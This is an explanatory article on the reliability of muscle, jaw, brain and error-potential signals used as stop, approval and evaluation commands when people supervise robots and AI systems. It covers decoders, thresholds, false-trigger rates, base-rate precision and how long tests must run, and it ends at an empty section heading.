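# The reliability of muscle, facial, brain and other human signals as commands for AI systems under human oversight

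## How a human signal becomes a command

Under human oversight, a person watches what an AI system does and can intervene. To intervene, the person has to send the system a signal it can read. This is usually a click or a key press, but engineers have also built systems that take commands from tensed muscles, facial movements, eye movements, speech and the brain's electrical activity. A control signal is anything a person produces, by body, voice or device, that a system reads as a command or a judgment.

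Much of the work on muscle and brain signals began as a way to help people who cannot use their hands, and that remains one of its main uses. Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, describe a twelve-day trial in which a user with paralysis in all four limbs controlled a household robot with a pair of sleeves that read the remaining muscle activity in the user's forearms. Similar techniques now appear in wristbands for operating computers and in experiments where people supervise robots. The engineering problem is much the same in each case. Muscles tense and brains respond all day for reasons unrelated to the machine, and software has to pick out the few signals that the person meant as commands.

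### From judgment to action

In *Towards BCI-actuated smart wheelchair system*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2018) built a robotic wheelchair that the rider controls partly by clenching the jaw. In manual mode, the rider picks a direction from a screen and clenches to confirm it. The chair then moves until the rider clenches again, for example because it is heading for a table.

The stop begins with a judgment (the chair is going to hit the table) and an intention (make it stop). The intention produces a bodily signal (clenched jaw muscles), which a sensor (an electrode on the scalp) picks up. A program called the decoder then turns the sensor readings into a command or "no command". Tang and colleagues' decoder takes 200 milliseconds of the electrode's voltage, keeps the frequencies between 55 and 77 hertz, and computes the variance as a measure of signal strength. The variance normally stays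 below 100 but climbs into the thousands during a clench, and the decoder counts anything above 1,500 as a clench. It registers a command when two clenched readings are followed by two relaxed ones. The chair's software then looks up what a clench means at that moment, and the motors act.

Each of these links can fail. The rider may misjudge the distance or not be looking, and no sensor can correct that. People also approve actions they have not reviewed, a problem studied separately. Someone who judges the situation correctly and has a clear intention can still make the wrong movement. Kaifosh and Reardon (2025) tested a muscle-reading wristband in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* and found that some of the errors came from people performing the wrong gesture. People made similar mistakes when they did the same task with an ordinary game controller.

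A person may not be able to produce the signal reliably. *Activating effective functional hand movements in individuals with complete tetraplegia* describes two participants who could choose how to trigger electrical stimulation of a paralysed hand. One used small contractions of neck and shoulder muscles. The other could not contract those muscles reliably and pressed buttons on the headrest instead. Sensors also shift on the skin and pick up activity from sources other than the intended one.

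The decoder's rule can also work less well in an emergency than in the laboratory. Because Tang and colleagues' decoder waits for the jaw to relax, a rider who clenches in alarm cannot stop the chair until they relax their jaw. Even a correctly decoded clench can produce the wrong command, because its meaning depends on what the chair is doing. If the chair has just halted by itself to avoid a collision, it returns to its opening menu, where the same clench selects a control mode. The machine can also add a delay. In *A Supplementary System for a Brain-Machine Interface Based on Jaw Artifacts* (Costa, Hortal and colleagues, 2014), volunteers steered a robot arm by clenching, and communication between the programs delayed the arm's movement by up to half a second.

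### Muscle and brain sensors

Surface electromyography (surface EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. When the nervous system activates a muscle, its fibres produce small voltages, and the electrode picks up their sum. The signal is easy to distinguish from background noise, but involuntary contractions produce it as well as voluntary ones.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, each of which picks up the combined firing of a great many nerve cells. The tissue in between weakens the signals and mixes those from different parts of the brain. Electrical activity from the face and jaw muscles easily drowns out the faint useful signal. According to the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, muscle activity can be 10 to 200 times larger than EEG at frequencies between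 20 and 100 hertz.

That ratio explains why the wheelchair, which its makers present as brain-controlled, also relies on the rider's jaw. The rider chooses a direction by brain signal, but the makers wanted something more dependable for confirming the choice and stopping the chair, so they used a jaw muscle signal. An electrode in the EEG cap reads this signal, which is the chair's most reliable command even though EEG researchers usually try to filter out muscle activity.

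The two sensors also suit different speeds. In *Review of electroencephalography and electromyography research in robotics*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) assign surface EMG to continuous control of movement, with delays of roughly 10 to 30 milliseconds from signal to robot. They reserve EEG for occasional decisions that can tolerate delays of 200 to 500 milliseconds, such as switching modes or confirming a goal.

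### What the signal is for

In oversight, a control signal can approve a proposed action, stop an action under way, correct the machine by replacing its choice with another, or evaluate what the machine did. An evaluating signal records how good or bad the person finds the machine's action but doesn't order anything. The wheelchair rider's clench approves a direction at one moment and stops the chair at another. *Rethinking Brain–Computer Interfaces for Soft Robotic Systems* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluating use, in which a learning robot treats brain signals as a reward and adjusts its behaviour to them.

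The effect of a decoding error depends on what the signal is used for. If the decoder registers an approval that nobody gave, the system starts an unwanted action. For stop commands, the dangerous error is missing a real one, since an accidental stop usually only causes a delay. A mistaken evaluation may have no visible effect until the system has learned from many of them.

A jaw clench is also a deliberate signal, but other signals are spontaneous, meaning the person does not choose to send them. A much-studied example is the error-related potential, a brain response that follows when a person notices a mistake. Alimardani and Hiraki (2020), in *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*, report that it appears when people make a mistake themselves, when they learn of one from feedback, and when they watch somebody else make one. Supervisors mostly watch, so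 the last case makes the signal attractive for supervision.

*Plug-and-play supervisory control using muscle and brain signals* (DelPreto, Salazar Gomez and colleagues, 2020) combines involuntary and deliberate signals. Seven untrained people supervised a robot that was choosing among targets. EEG detected their involuntary response to the robot's errors, and surface EMG detected deliberate hand gestures to the left or right. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the system, says the supervisor mentally evaluates the robot's choice and then scrolls to the correct option by gesture.

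Brain-interface researchers distinguish between active, reactive and passive interfaces. In an active interface, the person performs a mental task, such as imagining a hand movement. In a reactive one, the person attends to a stimulus and the system reads the brain's response. The wheelchair's direction menu works this way, with six boxes flashing in random order while the rider attends to one. A passive interface uses brain activity that the person is not producing for control. *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* notes that only active and reactive interfaces let a person change something intentionally.

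An error-related potential is therefore evidence that the supervisor noticed something wrong, but not that they wanted the robot to stop. They may have seen a harmless slip and be content to let the robot continue. So even a decoder that identifies the brain response perfectly could issue a stop command that the supervisor never intended.

### Four kinds of error

Comparing what the person intended with what the system did gives four kinds of error:

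- A *false trigger* is a command that the system registers when the person intended none.
- A *miss* is an intended command that the system does not register.
- A *wrong command* is an intended command that the system registers as a different one.
- *Delay* is the time that passes before an intended command takes effect. A stop that comes too late is worth no more than a miss.

A system can mistake one command for another only if it recognises several, and researchers usually report these errors in a confusion matrix, a table that compares the expected command with the detected one. Kaifosh and Reardon built one from 24 people who were new to the wristband and who made seven kinds of gesture on request. The system correctly detected 89% to 95% of gestures, depending on the kind. It did worst when people pressed the index finger to the thumb and held it there, which it mistook for the middle-finger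 version 5.7% of the time. If the index finger meant "approve" and the middle finger meant "refuse", the system would read about one approval in 18 as a refusal.

Part of the delay in a command comes from the person. In Tang and colleagues' trial, the decoder could in principle register a clench within a second, but participants took between 1.9 and 4.4 seconds on average to confirm a selection after it appeared on the screen. They spent much of that time seeing the selection and deciding to clench. A rider already watching for trouble might well be faster. But if a stop took as long as a confirmation, a chair moving at 0.4 metres per second, the top speed in its navigation settings, would travel another 0.8 to 1.8 metres.

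### The idle period

Most of the time, a supervisor does not intend to give the machine a command. Brain-interface papers call this idle time the no-control state. Someone who gives twenty one-second commands in an eight-hour shift is idle for more than 99.9% of it. A false trigger can occur at any point in that time, so a decoder that is very rarely wrong at any one moment can still trigger falsely many times a day.

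In many laboratory tests, the experimenter tells the participant when to act, and the decoder only has to work out which command the participant is giving. *Toward a Semi-Self-Paced EEG Brain Computer Interface* objects that such designs avoid the question of whether the person is making a choice at all. *Performance of a Self-Paced Brain Computer Interface* distinguishes synchronized systems from self-paced ones. A synchronized system accepts commands only in time slots that it sets, and can be right more than 90% of the time within them, but most such systems assume that the person will give a command in every slot. A self-paced system is always available and has to recognise when the person does not want to give a command. An emergency stop has to be self-paced, because the person may need to use it before the next slot.

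The idle period is hard for a decoder to learn because it is so varied. A clench is one movement that can be learned from examples, whereas "not clenching" includes chewing, yawning, laughing, lifting a box and everything else a person does. Kaifosh and Reardon therefore collected idle behaviour deliberately. About a third of the recordings used to train their gesture decoder came from people doing things it should ignore, such as snapping their fingers or typing on a keyboard. Even so, gestures made up around 6% of the samples, far more than they would for somebody who only occasionally has to stop a machine. Costa and colleagues instead told their volunteers not to blink or move their necks except in rest periods. Results from such a session are informative about clenches but much less so about everyday movement.

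### The threshold

At each moment, a typical decoder scores how closely the sensor readings resemble a command. It issues the command when the score reaches a threshold that the designer picks. The table below applies three possible thresholds to invented scores for a stop command given by clenching the jaw.

| What the person is doing | Intends a stop? | Score | Threshold 30 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 70 |
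|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | No | 5 | no command | no command | no command |
| Talking | No | 20 | no command | no command | no command |
| Chewing | No | 40 | false trigger | no command | no command |
| Yawning | No | 60 | false trigger | false trigger | no command |
| Clenching weakly | Yes | 45 | detected | miss | miss |
| Clenching normally | Yes | 65 | detected | detected | miss |
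| Clenching hard | Yes | 90 | detected | detected | detected |

With the threshold at 30, the decoder catches all three intended stops but also halts the machine when the user eats or yawns. At 70, it avoids both false triggers but misses two of the three intended stops. No threshold can catch every intended stop and avoid every false trigger, because a yawn scores higher than a weak clench.

Engineers draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The vertical axis shows the detection rate, the share of intended commands that the decoder registers correctly. The horizontal axis shows the false-positive rate, the share of idle moments that it wrongly registers as commands. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. In the table, a threshold of 30 detects 100% of the stops at a false-positive rate of 50%, a threshold of 50 detects 67% at 25%, and a threshold of 70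 detects 33% at zero. Random guessing would give a diagonal line, and a perfect decoder would reach the top left corner. Changing the threshold moves the decoder along its curve, but raising the curve requires a cleaner signal or a better decoder.

A low false-positive rate can make a system look more reliable than it is. In 2007, *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface* reported a detection rate of about 40% at a false-positive rate of 1%, close to the best comparable EEG system of its day. But the decoder made many decisions every second, so a 1% rate meant one false activation every six seconds, which its developers considered unsuitable for real use. The first step in judging any of these signals is to convert such percentages into false triggers per hour.

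The wheelchair's jaw signal is one of the easier signals to turn into a command. Normal readings are below 100 and clenches reach the thousands, so a threshold of 1,500 falls in a wide gap between them. The seven participants produced no false triggers, even though the test deliberately had them drink and talk. The test did not include a meal, however, and chewing uses the same temple muscle as clenching.

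Where the gap is narrower, a designer can at least decide which error does less damage. *Human Robot Interface for Assistive Grasping* (2018) describes a menu that a user operates with a single muscle sensor. Medium flexes happen by accident much more often than strong ones, so a medium flex only moves the highlight, and selecting an option takes a strong flex. Costa and colleagues instead set their robot arm's thresholds to make jaw clenches easy to register, and some users then had trouble producing the relaxed state. Relaxing stopped the arm, so leftover tension in the jaw counted as a command to move when the user wanted it to stop.

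## Calculating what a false-trigger rate means

### From decisions to hours

Converting a false-positive rate into errors per hour requires knowing how often the decoder makes a decision:

false outputs per idle hour = false-positive rate × decisions per second × 3,600

A decoder that makes 80 decisions a second makes 288,000 an hour. If 99.9% of its decisions are correct while the user is idle, it still produces 288 false outputs per idle hour, almost five a minute.

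Decision rates differ widely between systems. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* gives 16 commands a second as an example for self-paced brain interfaces. The muscle-reading wristband that Kaifosh and Reardon tested produces 200 outputs a second. An error rate of 0.1% would mean 58 false outputs an hour at the slower rate and 720 at the faster one. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a robot-arm controller with a false-positive rate of 1.25%. Depending on the decision rate, that could mean 720 false outputs an hour (at 16 decisions a second) or 11 (at one decision every four seconds).

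False outputs also tend to come in clusters, because a decoder usually judges a window of recent signal and successive windows overlap. *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations* (Eddy, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) describes an armband that switches gesture control on or off when the wearer snaps their fingers. Every 50 milliseconds, its decoder compares the latest second of muscle activity with recorded snaps. Each window shares 95% of its data with the one before, so a brief twitch that resembles a snap can affect 20 windows in a row. If the decoder that makes 80 decisions a second used quarter-second windows, a twitch could also affect 20 of them, and the decoder's 288 false outputs might come from only about 15 twitches.

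Designers usually merge or filter such clusters before anything reaches the machine. Kaifosh and Reardon discard most gestures detected within 50 milliseconds of another. Eddy and colleagues take a majority vote over five successive comparisons, which removes isolated errors but not a disturbance that lasts a second. For a stop command, the number of separate events matters more than the number of outputs, because repeated outputs have no effect once the machine has stopped. With an on-off switch, however, two false outputs close together could turn control on and then off.

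Researchers who build automatic detectors for epileptic seizures also have to find rare events in long recordings. *SzCORE* (2024), a framework for evaluating such detectors, warns that scoring each sample and scoring each event can make performance look very different. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (2025) describes a competition that scored events. A detection counted as correct if it overlapped a real seizure and as false if it overlapped none, and the organisers reported false detections per day. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) notes that this kind of scoring has no true negatives. Idle time does not divide naturally into events that the detector correctly ignored, so there is no total from which to calculate a percentage, and the natural measure is false detections per hour or per day.

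The armband results look quite different when expressed as false triggers per hour. Eddy and colleagues report that their system ignored more than 99.9% of unintended inputs. At 20 decisions a second, an error rate of 0.1% would allow up to 72 false triggers an hour. Twenty people each spent 20 minutes walking, writing, typing, using a phone and driving in a simulator, and 18 of them had no false triggers. One participant had seven, a rate of 21 an hour, although the decoder was wrong in only about 0.03% of its decisions for that person.

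### How many triggers are intended

The next thing a designer needs to know is the precision: when the machine registers a command, how likely is it that the person intended one? In an average day, the decoder registers some intended commands and adds some false triggers, so:

precision = (detection rate × commands per day) ÷ (detection rate × commands per day + false-trigger rate × idle hours per day)

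Suppose a decoder detects 95% of intended commands and produces one false trigger an hour. Its user is awake for 16 hours a day and intends two commands in that time. On average, the decoder registers 1.9 intended commands and 16 false ones a day, so its precision, the share of registered commands that were intended, is 1.9 ÷ 17.9, or about 11%. Perfect detection would barely change this figure, since 2 ÷ 18 is also about 11%. Reducing false triggers to one every ten hours, with detection still at 95%, would raise precision to about 54%.

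The frequency of real commands has just as much influence. The table shows precision for the same 16 hours and 95% detection rate.

| False triggers per hour | 2 commands a day | 20 commands a day | 200 commands a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 11% | 54% |
| 1 | 11% | 54% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

A signal that works well for browsing menus all day can be a poor emergency stop, even with the same decoder and wearer, because the stop is used so rarely that false triggers outnumber real ones.

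Overlooking this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers a computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it caught only 70% of the intrusion records, the share of genuine alarms would fall from 66% to 58%. But if it caught them all and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, that share would drop to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that such a detector is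 limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, which developers should compare with the number of real events they expect.

Laboratory sessions can hide the problem because participants give commands so often. In *Associative cued asynchronous BCI induces cortical plasticity in stroke patients*, nine people attempted movements while a brain interface tried to detect them. In its self-paced mode, the system detected 83% of attempts, with 0.99 false positives a minute, or about 59 an hour. A session lasted about nine minutes and contained about 62 attempts, so roughly 85% of detections were correct. If someone wore the same system for a 16-hour day and attempted only two commands, about one trigger in 575 would be intended, assuming the same rates.

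Overall accuracy does not reveal this. For the user who gives two one-second commands a day, a decoder that never registered anything would be right in more than 99.99% of seconds. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* suggests precision-recall curves as one suitable measure for a hospital call bell operated by brain signals. These curves plot precision against the detection rate (recall) at each threshold. They reflect everyday use only if commands are about as rare in the test data as in everyday life, or if the researchers correct for the difference.

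### Setting the threshold by cost

A precision of 11% may be acceptable for a stop command. Suppose a false stop does one unit of harm, perhaps a minute's delay, and a missed stop does 1,000 because somebody may get hurt. The 16 false stops in the example then do 16 units of harm a day, and the 1.9 detected stops prevent 1,900. If the same triggers approved irreversible actions, a false approval might do 1,000 units of harm and a missed one only one unit. The false approvals would then do 16,000 units of harm a day, and the detected ones would prevent 1.9.

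The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single decision. Let p be the probability that the person intends the command before the decoder looks at the signal. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the signal: how many times more probable the sensor readings are if the person intends the command than if they do not. By Bayes' theorem:

odds of intent after the reading = likelihood ratio × p ÷ (1 − p)

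Let q be the probability of intent after the reading, F the cost of a false trigger and M the cost of a miss. Issuing the command has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, because it does harm only if the person did not intend it. Withholding it has an expected cost of q × M. Issuing is cheaper when q ÷ (1 − q), the odds of intent, exceeds F ÷ M. Substituting the odds from Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

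issue the command if likelihood ratio > (1 − p) ÷ p × F ÷ M

If the person intends to stop the machine in two of the 57,600 seconds in a 16-hour day, p is 1 in 28,800 and (1 − p) ÷ p is about 28,800. With F = 1 and M = 1,000, the threshold is about 29. The machine should therefore stop on a reading that is 29 times as likely when the person intends a stop as when they don't, even though the chance that they intended one is then only about 1 in 1,000.

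If the signal approves an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a company's records, a false approval might be 1,000 times as bad as a miss, which the person can fix by repeating the gesture. With the same p, the threshold is then 28.8 million. A reading that accompanies 90% of deliberate approvals would have to occur by accident less than once in about 8,900 idle hours.

Accepting approvals only while a prompt is on the screen makes the decoder's task much easier. If the person approves half the actions the system asks about, and the decoder treats each prompt as one decision, p is 0.5 and the threshold falls to 1,000. This is still demanding, but it is 28,800 times lower than before.

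The rule is reliable only if it weights the consequences of each error accurately. A reading that occurs in 90% of deliberate stops and 3% of idle seconds has a likelihood ratio of 30, just enough to trigger a stop. It would also halt the machine about 108 times an hour, and the user would soon switch the signal off. Axelsson cites research on industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. F, the weight given to a false stop, should therefore include the risk that people disable or ignore the system. If that raised F from 1 to 50, the likelihood ratio needed for a stop would rise to 1,440.

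Eddy and colleagues favour avoiding false triggers over avoiding misses, because a user can repeat a missed gesture, whereas a false trigger can end a phone call or send a robot the wrong way. Their participants mostly agreed, and one compared the stricter setting to the cover over a big red button, though people became frustrated when they had to snap several times in a row. The preference makes sense for commands that can wait, but not for an emergency stop, where there may be no time for a second attempt.

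A decoder's score may also differ from the actual probability that the user made a gesture. Kaifosh and Reardon's decoder registers a gesture when its estimated probability exceeds 0.35, a threshold they chose by testing different settings on separate validation data. About 6% of the training samples were gestures. Even if the scores are accurate probabilities at that frequency, a score of 0.35 would correspond to a probability well under 1% for someone who gives two commands a day. To apply the cost rule, the designer has to recalculate the probability using the expected frequency of gestures instead of the training frequency.

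### How long a test has to run

Developers often test a decoder for a while and see no false triggers. Suppose false triggers occur independently, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−rT). This falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

r = 3 ÷ T false triggers per hour

If the true rate were higher than this, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one false trigger. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the equivalent rule to surgeons. After n operations without a particular complication, its risk could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, provided n is more than 30.

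To show that a decoder triggers falsely less than once per 1,000 hours, a team therefore needs about 3,000 hours without a false trigger. One person would have to wear the device 16 hours a day for 188 days, or 20 people could each wear it that long daily for nine to ten days. A single false trigger raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ T, so the team would then need about 4,700 hours in total.

A short test cannot rule out a high false-trigger rate. Eddy and colleagues set each person's threshold so that one minute of pretend daily activity produced no false positives, but that result is compatible with up to 180 false triggers an hour. Their main test covered about 6.7 hours of daily activities across all 20 people. Even with no false triggers, the upper bound would have been 0.45 an hour, or about seven in a waking day. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* suggests that researchers measure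 the cumulative risk of errors over periods from several hours to several days.

Treating the upper bound as a best estimate can do harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the risk of events that have not yet happened, warns that deliberately cautious bounds may backfire in later calculations. For instance, a designer who treated 0.45 false stops an hour as the actual rate might raise the threshold and needlessly miss more real stops. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose a team tests ten activities for ten hours each and records no false triggers. Each activity has an upper bound of 0.3 false triggers an hour, so the average of the ten bounds is also 0.3. Pooling the 100 hours gives a bound of 0.03 for a day divided equally among those activities.

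The tester also has to know which triggers were false. Nobody can observe a person's intention directly, so, as *Self-Paced (Asynchronous) BCI Control of a Wheelchair in Virtual Environments* explains, either the system tells the person when to act or the person reports whether each command was right. *Comparison between covert sound-production task (sound-imagery) vs. motor-imagery for onset detection* describes the second approach. Whenever the brain interface detected a command, a window asked users whether they had intended it, and users pressed a key when an attempted command did not work. This lets people act when they like, but the questions interrupt them and the results depend on accurate answers.

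An error measure can also leave out false triggers entirely. In offline tests, Kaifosh and Reardon mainly used the share of prompted gestures that the decoder classified as a different gesture. They excluded prompts that could not be matched to any detected gesture, partly because participants sometimes failed to make the gesture. This measure helps compare how well decoders tell gestures apart, but it counts neither misses nor detections when nobody made a gesture.

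### How daily life breaks the assumptions

The 3 ÷ T rule assumes that false triggers are independent, but chewing a meal or wearing a loose electrode can cause a series of them. Treating each series as one event makes the calculation more reasonable, though the bound then applies to the rate of series. If a typical series contains five false triggers, T hours of testing without a false trigger only shows that the rate of individual triggers is below about 15 ÷ T.

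The false-trigger rate also changes with what people are doing. A test can still give a valid overall rate if it includes activities in the same proportions as everyday life. But a hundred hours of testing people sitting still provide little information about the rate while they garden. *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) points out that a decoder can correctly tell activity from rest and still encounter activity that matches none of its commands. Tests have to include such activities, and a few minutes of each will not reveal rare problems.

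Reliability also varies between people. In the armband study, one person produced seven false triggers, which would mean something very different if they had been spread over seven people. Eddy and colleagues attribute them to an overly permissive threshold and left that participant out of the main results. They also excluded someone with muscle fatigue, whose snaps the system missed 141 times. Both exclusions make the typical result clearer, but a product would have to work for tired people and despite bad calibration. Recording more hours from the same few users doesn't solve this. By the surgeons' rule, even if none of 60 users in a trial has serious trouble, 5% of future users still could.

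Finally, the rule assumes that nobody adjusted the settings using the test data. A designer can always raise the threshold until a recording contains no false triggers, but that result is no evidence of how many the next recording will contain. *Ictal autonomic changes as a tool for seizure detection*, a review of 21 studies, found that ten had trained and tested their algorithms on the same dataset.

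Medical device trials have stricter rules. *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* describes a trial of a wrist-worn detector in which the US Food and Drug Administration required the developers to freeze the algorithm. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* follows a validation standard that calls for predefined cutoffs, real-time detection, several medical centres, and at least 20 patients and 30 seizures. A decoder that keeps adapting to its user is harder to assess this way. Eddy and colleagues propose temporarily relaxing the threshold when someone seems to be repeating a missed gesture. This might well reduce frustration, but the false-trigger rate measured with a fixed threshold would no longer apply.

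### What a reliability report should state

At a 2013 workshop, brain-interface researchers agreed on checklists for reporting performance, which Thompson, Quitadamo and colleagues (2014), in *Performance measurement for brain–computer or brain–machine interfaces*, then published. They recommend reporting how often the system leaves standby unintentionally in a given period, together with how long a user takes to leave it on purpose. They also ask for confidence intervals, the amount of data per participant and a diagram of the task's timing. To judge whether a signal is suitable for controlling a machine, a reader needs:

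- the number of idle hours and of false triggers, with the rule for merging outputs into events
- what people were doing during those hours, and for how long
- the number of users, how the researchers chose them and whether they excluded anyone
- the detection rate at the same threshold that produced the false-trigger rate, and whether the researchers fixed that threshold before the test
- the delay between a person's attempt and the machine's response, including the slowest cases
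- the results for each person as well as the average

If both rates must use the same threshold, a developer can't combine the high detection rate of a sensitive setting with the low false-trigger rate of a strict one. The delay matters because waiting for more evidence can improve both rates but delays the stop.

An average false-trigger rate can differ greatly from the rates individual people experience. In an invented example, 40 people wear a wristband at home for ten days, 16 hours a day, with the threshold fixed beforehand. They have 32 false triggers in 6,400 nearly idle hours, an average of one every 200 hours. But 26 of those come from two people, who average one about every 12 hours, while the other 38 average one about every 1,000 hours.

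## Muscle signals

Engineers were using muscle signals to operate artificial limbs in the 1950s, and wristbands now use them to control computers. Both devices turn muscle activity into commands through much the same steps.

### From muscle to command

Each motor nerve cell in the spinal cord controls a group of muscle fibres, and together they form a motor unit. When the cell fires, a brief voltage pulse travels along the fibres. To contract a muscle harder, the nervous system makes the muscle's motor units fire faster and activates more of them, so the total voltage rises with effort. The pulses can occur even if the contraction is too weak to move the limb, so the user in Yang and colleagues' home trial, who had been paralysed in all four limbs for 19 years, could still produce several distinct signals in each forearm.

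Electrodes usually work in pairs that record the difference in voltage between two nearby points on the skin, which cancels interference that reaches both. Kaifosh and Reardon's wristband has 16 such channels around the wrist and reads each one 2,000 times a second. Yang and colleagues' sleeves cover each forearm with a grid of 128 electrodes, so the exact position of any one electrode matters less.

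Filters then remove frequencies at which interference outweighs muscle activity. Electrodes moving against the skin mostly cause slow changes in voltage, so Kaifosh and Reardon remove everything below 40 hertz. Many systems also remove a narrow band around 50 or 60 hertz, where mains electricity interferes with the signal.

Yang and colleagues divide the filtered signal into windows of 80 milliseconds and start a new one every 40 milliseconds. A designer can summarise each window with a few numbers, called features, such as how strong the signal is or how often it changes direction. The most common measure of strength is the root mean square of the N voltage readings in the window:

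RMS = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) ÷ N)

Yang and colleagues calculate this for every electrode and arrange the results as a map of the forearm, on which each gesture produces a different pattern. A small neural network of the kind used for images then classifies the map. Kaifosh and Reardon feed the filtered voltages directly into a larger network without calculating features first. After training, the network's first layer responded to patterns that resembled the pulses of motor units, although nobody had programmed it to detect them.

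The network scores each possible gesture many times a second, and the software turns this stream of scores into single events. The wristband's software applies a threshold and accepts the release of a pinch only if the last event was the start of the same pinch, which rules out some impossible sequences. Yang and colleagues smooth the scores by averaging each new one with the running average of those before it. The robot then moves only if at least 6 of the latest 11 predictions agree on a gesture. Reaching this agreement takes about 240 to 440 milliseconds.

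### Why the same gesture looks different

A decoder learns from electrodes in particular places. If the band slides or turns, each electrode ends up over slightly different muscle fibres, and the same gesture produces a different pattern. Kaifosh and Reardon had people take the wristband off and put it back in a slightly different position between recordings, so that the training data would include this variation. Yang and colleagues, who had much less data, retrained the decoder instead. They did this twice on a typical day with more than four hours of use, usually because a sleeve had shifted or its contact with the skin had changed. Each day's training took about half an hour.

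Posture affects the signal because raising an arm uses other muscles and moves the skin under the electrodes. Sweat changes how well the skin conducts electricity. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (Hariri, Englehart and Scheme, 2026) lists arm position and sweat among the reasons users often have to recalibrate muscle-controlled devices, though the study did not measure either effect. Fatigue also changes the signal, because a tired muscle needs more motor units to produce the same force and its electrical activity shifts towards lower frequencies. Tired users may also be less consistent. On one day of the home trial, the user had not slept the night before and appeared to miss several of the cues to make a gesture.

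These problems can cause missed commands or false triggers. An electrode that loses contact may pick up nothing during a real gesture, or it may produce a burst of noise that looks like a contraction. Ordinary hand use mainly causes false triggers, because the muscles that pinch a finger and thumb together to send a command also hold a cup or turn a key.

People also differ in anatomy and in how they make a gesture. To measure this, Kaifosh and Reardon trained a separate decoder for each of 100 people and tested every decoder on all 100. For 98 of them, the decoder trained on their own recordings worked better than any of the other 99. Training a decoder on more of one person's data did little to improve its performance on other people.

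### Decoders for new users

A decoder trained on thousands of people handles such differences much better. Kaifosh and Reardon trained a gesture decoder on recordings from 4,800 people and tested it on 24 others. The participants steered a character around a grid by swiping a thumb along the hand, and tapped or pinched when prompted. All completed every trial, at a median of 0.88 gestures a second. A separate group of 23 people did the same task with an ordinary game controller at 1.45 a second.

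The 89% to 95% accuracy in this test is the share of registered gestures that matched the one on the screen. Gestures that the system failed to register are excluded, though they take time and so lower the number completed per second. The only gesture results that directly include misses are those for the 100 single-person decoders, for which Kaifosh and Reardon report the share of prompts where the decoder did not detect the correct gesture.

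The researchers first checked that every gesture worked for each person, and they coached about a fifth to a quarter of participants who made the movements unsuitably, such as by swiping too slowly. A product could offer the same help during setup, but the results come from people who had just practised and were concentrating on the task.

Kaifosh and Reardon report no false-trigger rate for idle time, either in the main text or in their account of the gesture tests. Their live task could not have provided one, because participants had to make one gesture after another. The decoder's training included idle behaviour, but the results do not show how well the decoder learned to ignore it. The study is strong evidence that new users can put on a wristband and give it commands within minutes, but it does not estimate how often the wristband would register an unintended approval during everyday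 activities such as washing up.

Hariri and colleagues tested whether a decoder that already works for new users improves when calibrated to the individual. Sixteen able-bodied people wore an eight-channel armband and moved a cursor by opening or closing the hand and bending the wrist either way. They stopped the cursor by relaxing. Each person tried nine decoders without being told which was which. Six had been trained on 306 other people, and three were calibrated with up to five examples of each gesture from the participant. To hit a target, participants had to move the cursor to it within eight seconds and keep it there for three-quarters of a second.

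On recorded gestures, the best calibrated decoder was right 90.6% of the time and the best uncalibrated one 73.1%. This advantage disappeared when people used the decoders live. Participants hit 67% to 68% of targets with the calibrated decoders and 65% to 73% with the uncalibrated ones, and the overall difference was well within what chance could produce. The calibrated decoders were also worse at stopping the cursor, which ran past the edge of the target by 19 to 21 pixels on average, compared with 6 to 12 pixels for the uncalibrated ones. The calibrated decoders also tended to move the cursor faster, but the difference in overshoot remained after Hariri and colleagues adjusted for speed.

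Hariri and colleagues suggest that calibration fits a decoder too closely to a few minutes of prompted gestures in a single posture, whereas people change their effort and posture when pursuing a target. Training on hundreds of people may produce a decoder that tolerates such changes. All the tests took place within about an hour of calibration, when a calibrated decoder should perform best.

The result is a reason to doubt that accuracy on recordings predicts performance in live control. It does not show that 73% accuracy is enough for supervising a machine. People steering a cursor can see it drift and correct it, so many errors delay them by only a fraction of a second. Someone who approves a payment or stops a machine with a single gesture cannot correct a decoding error before it takes effect.

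### Activation without intent

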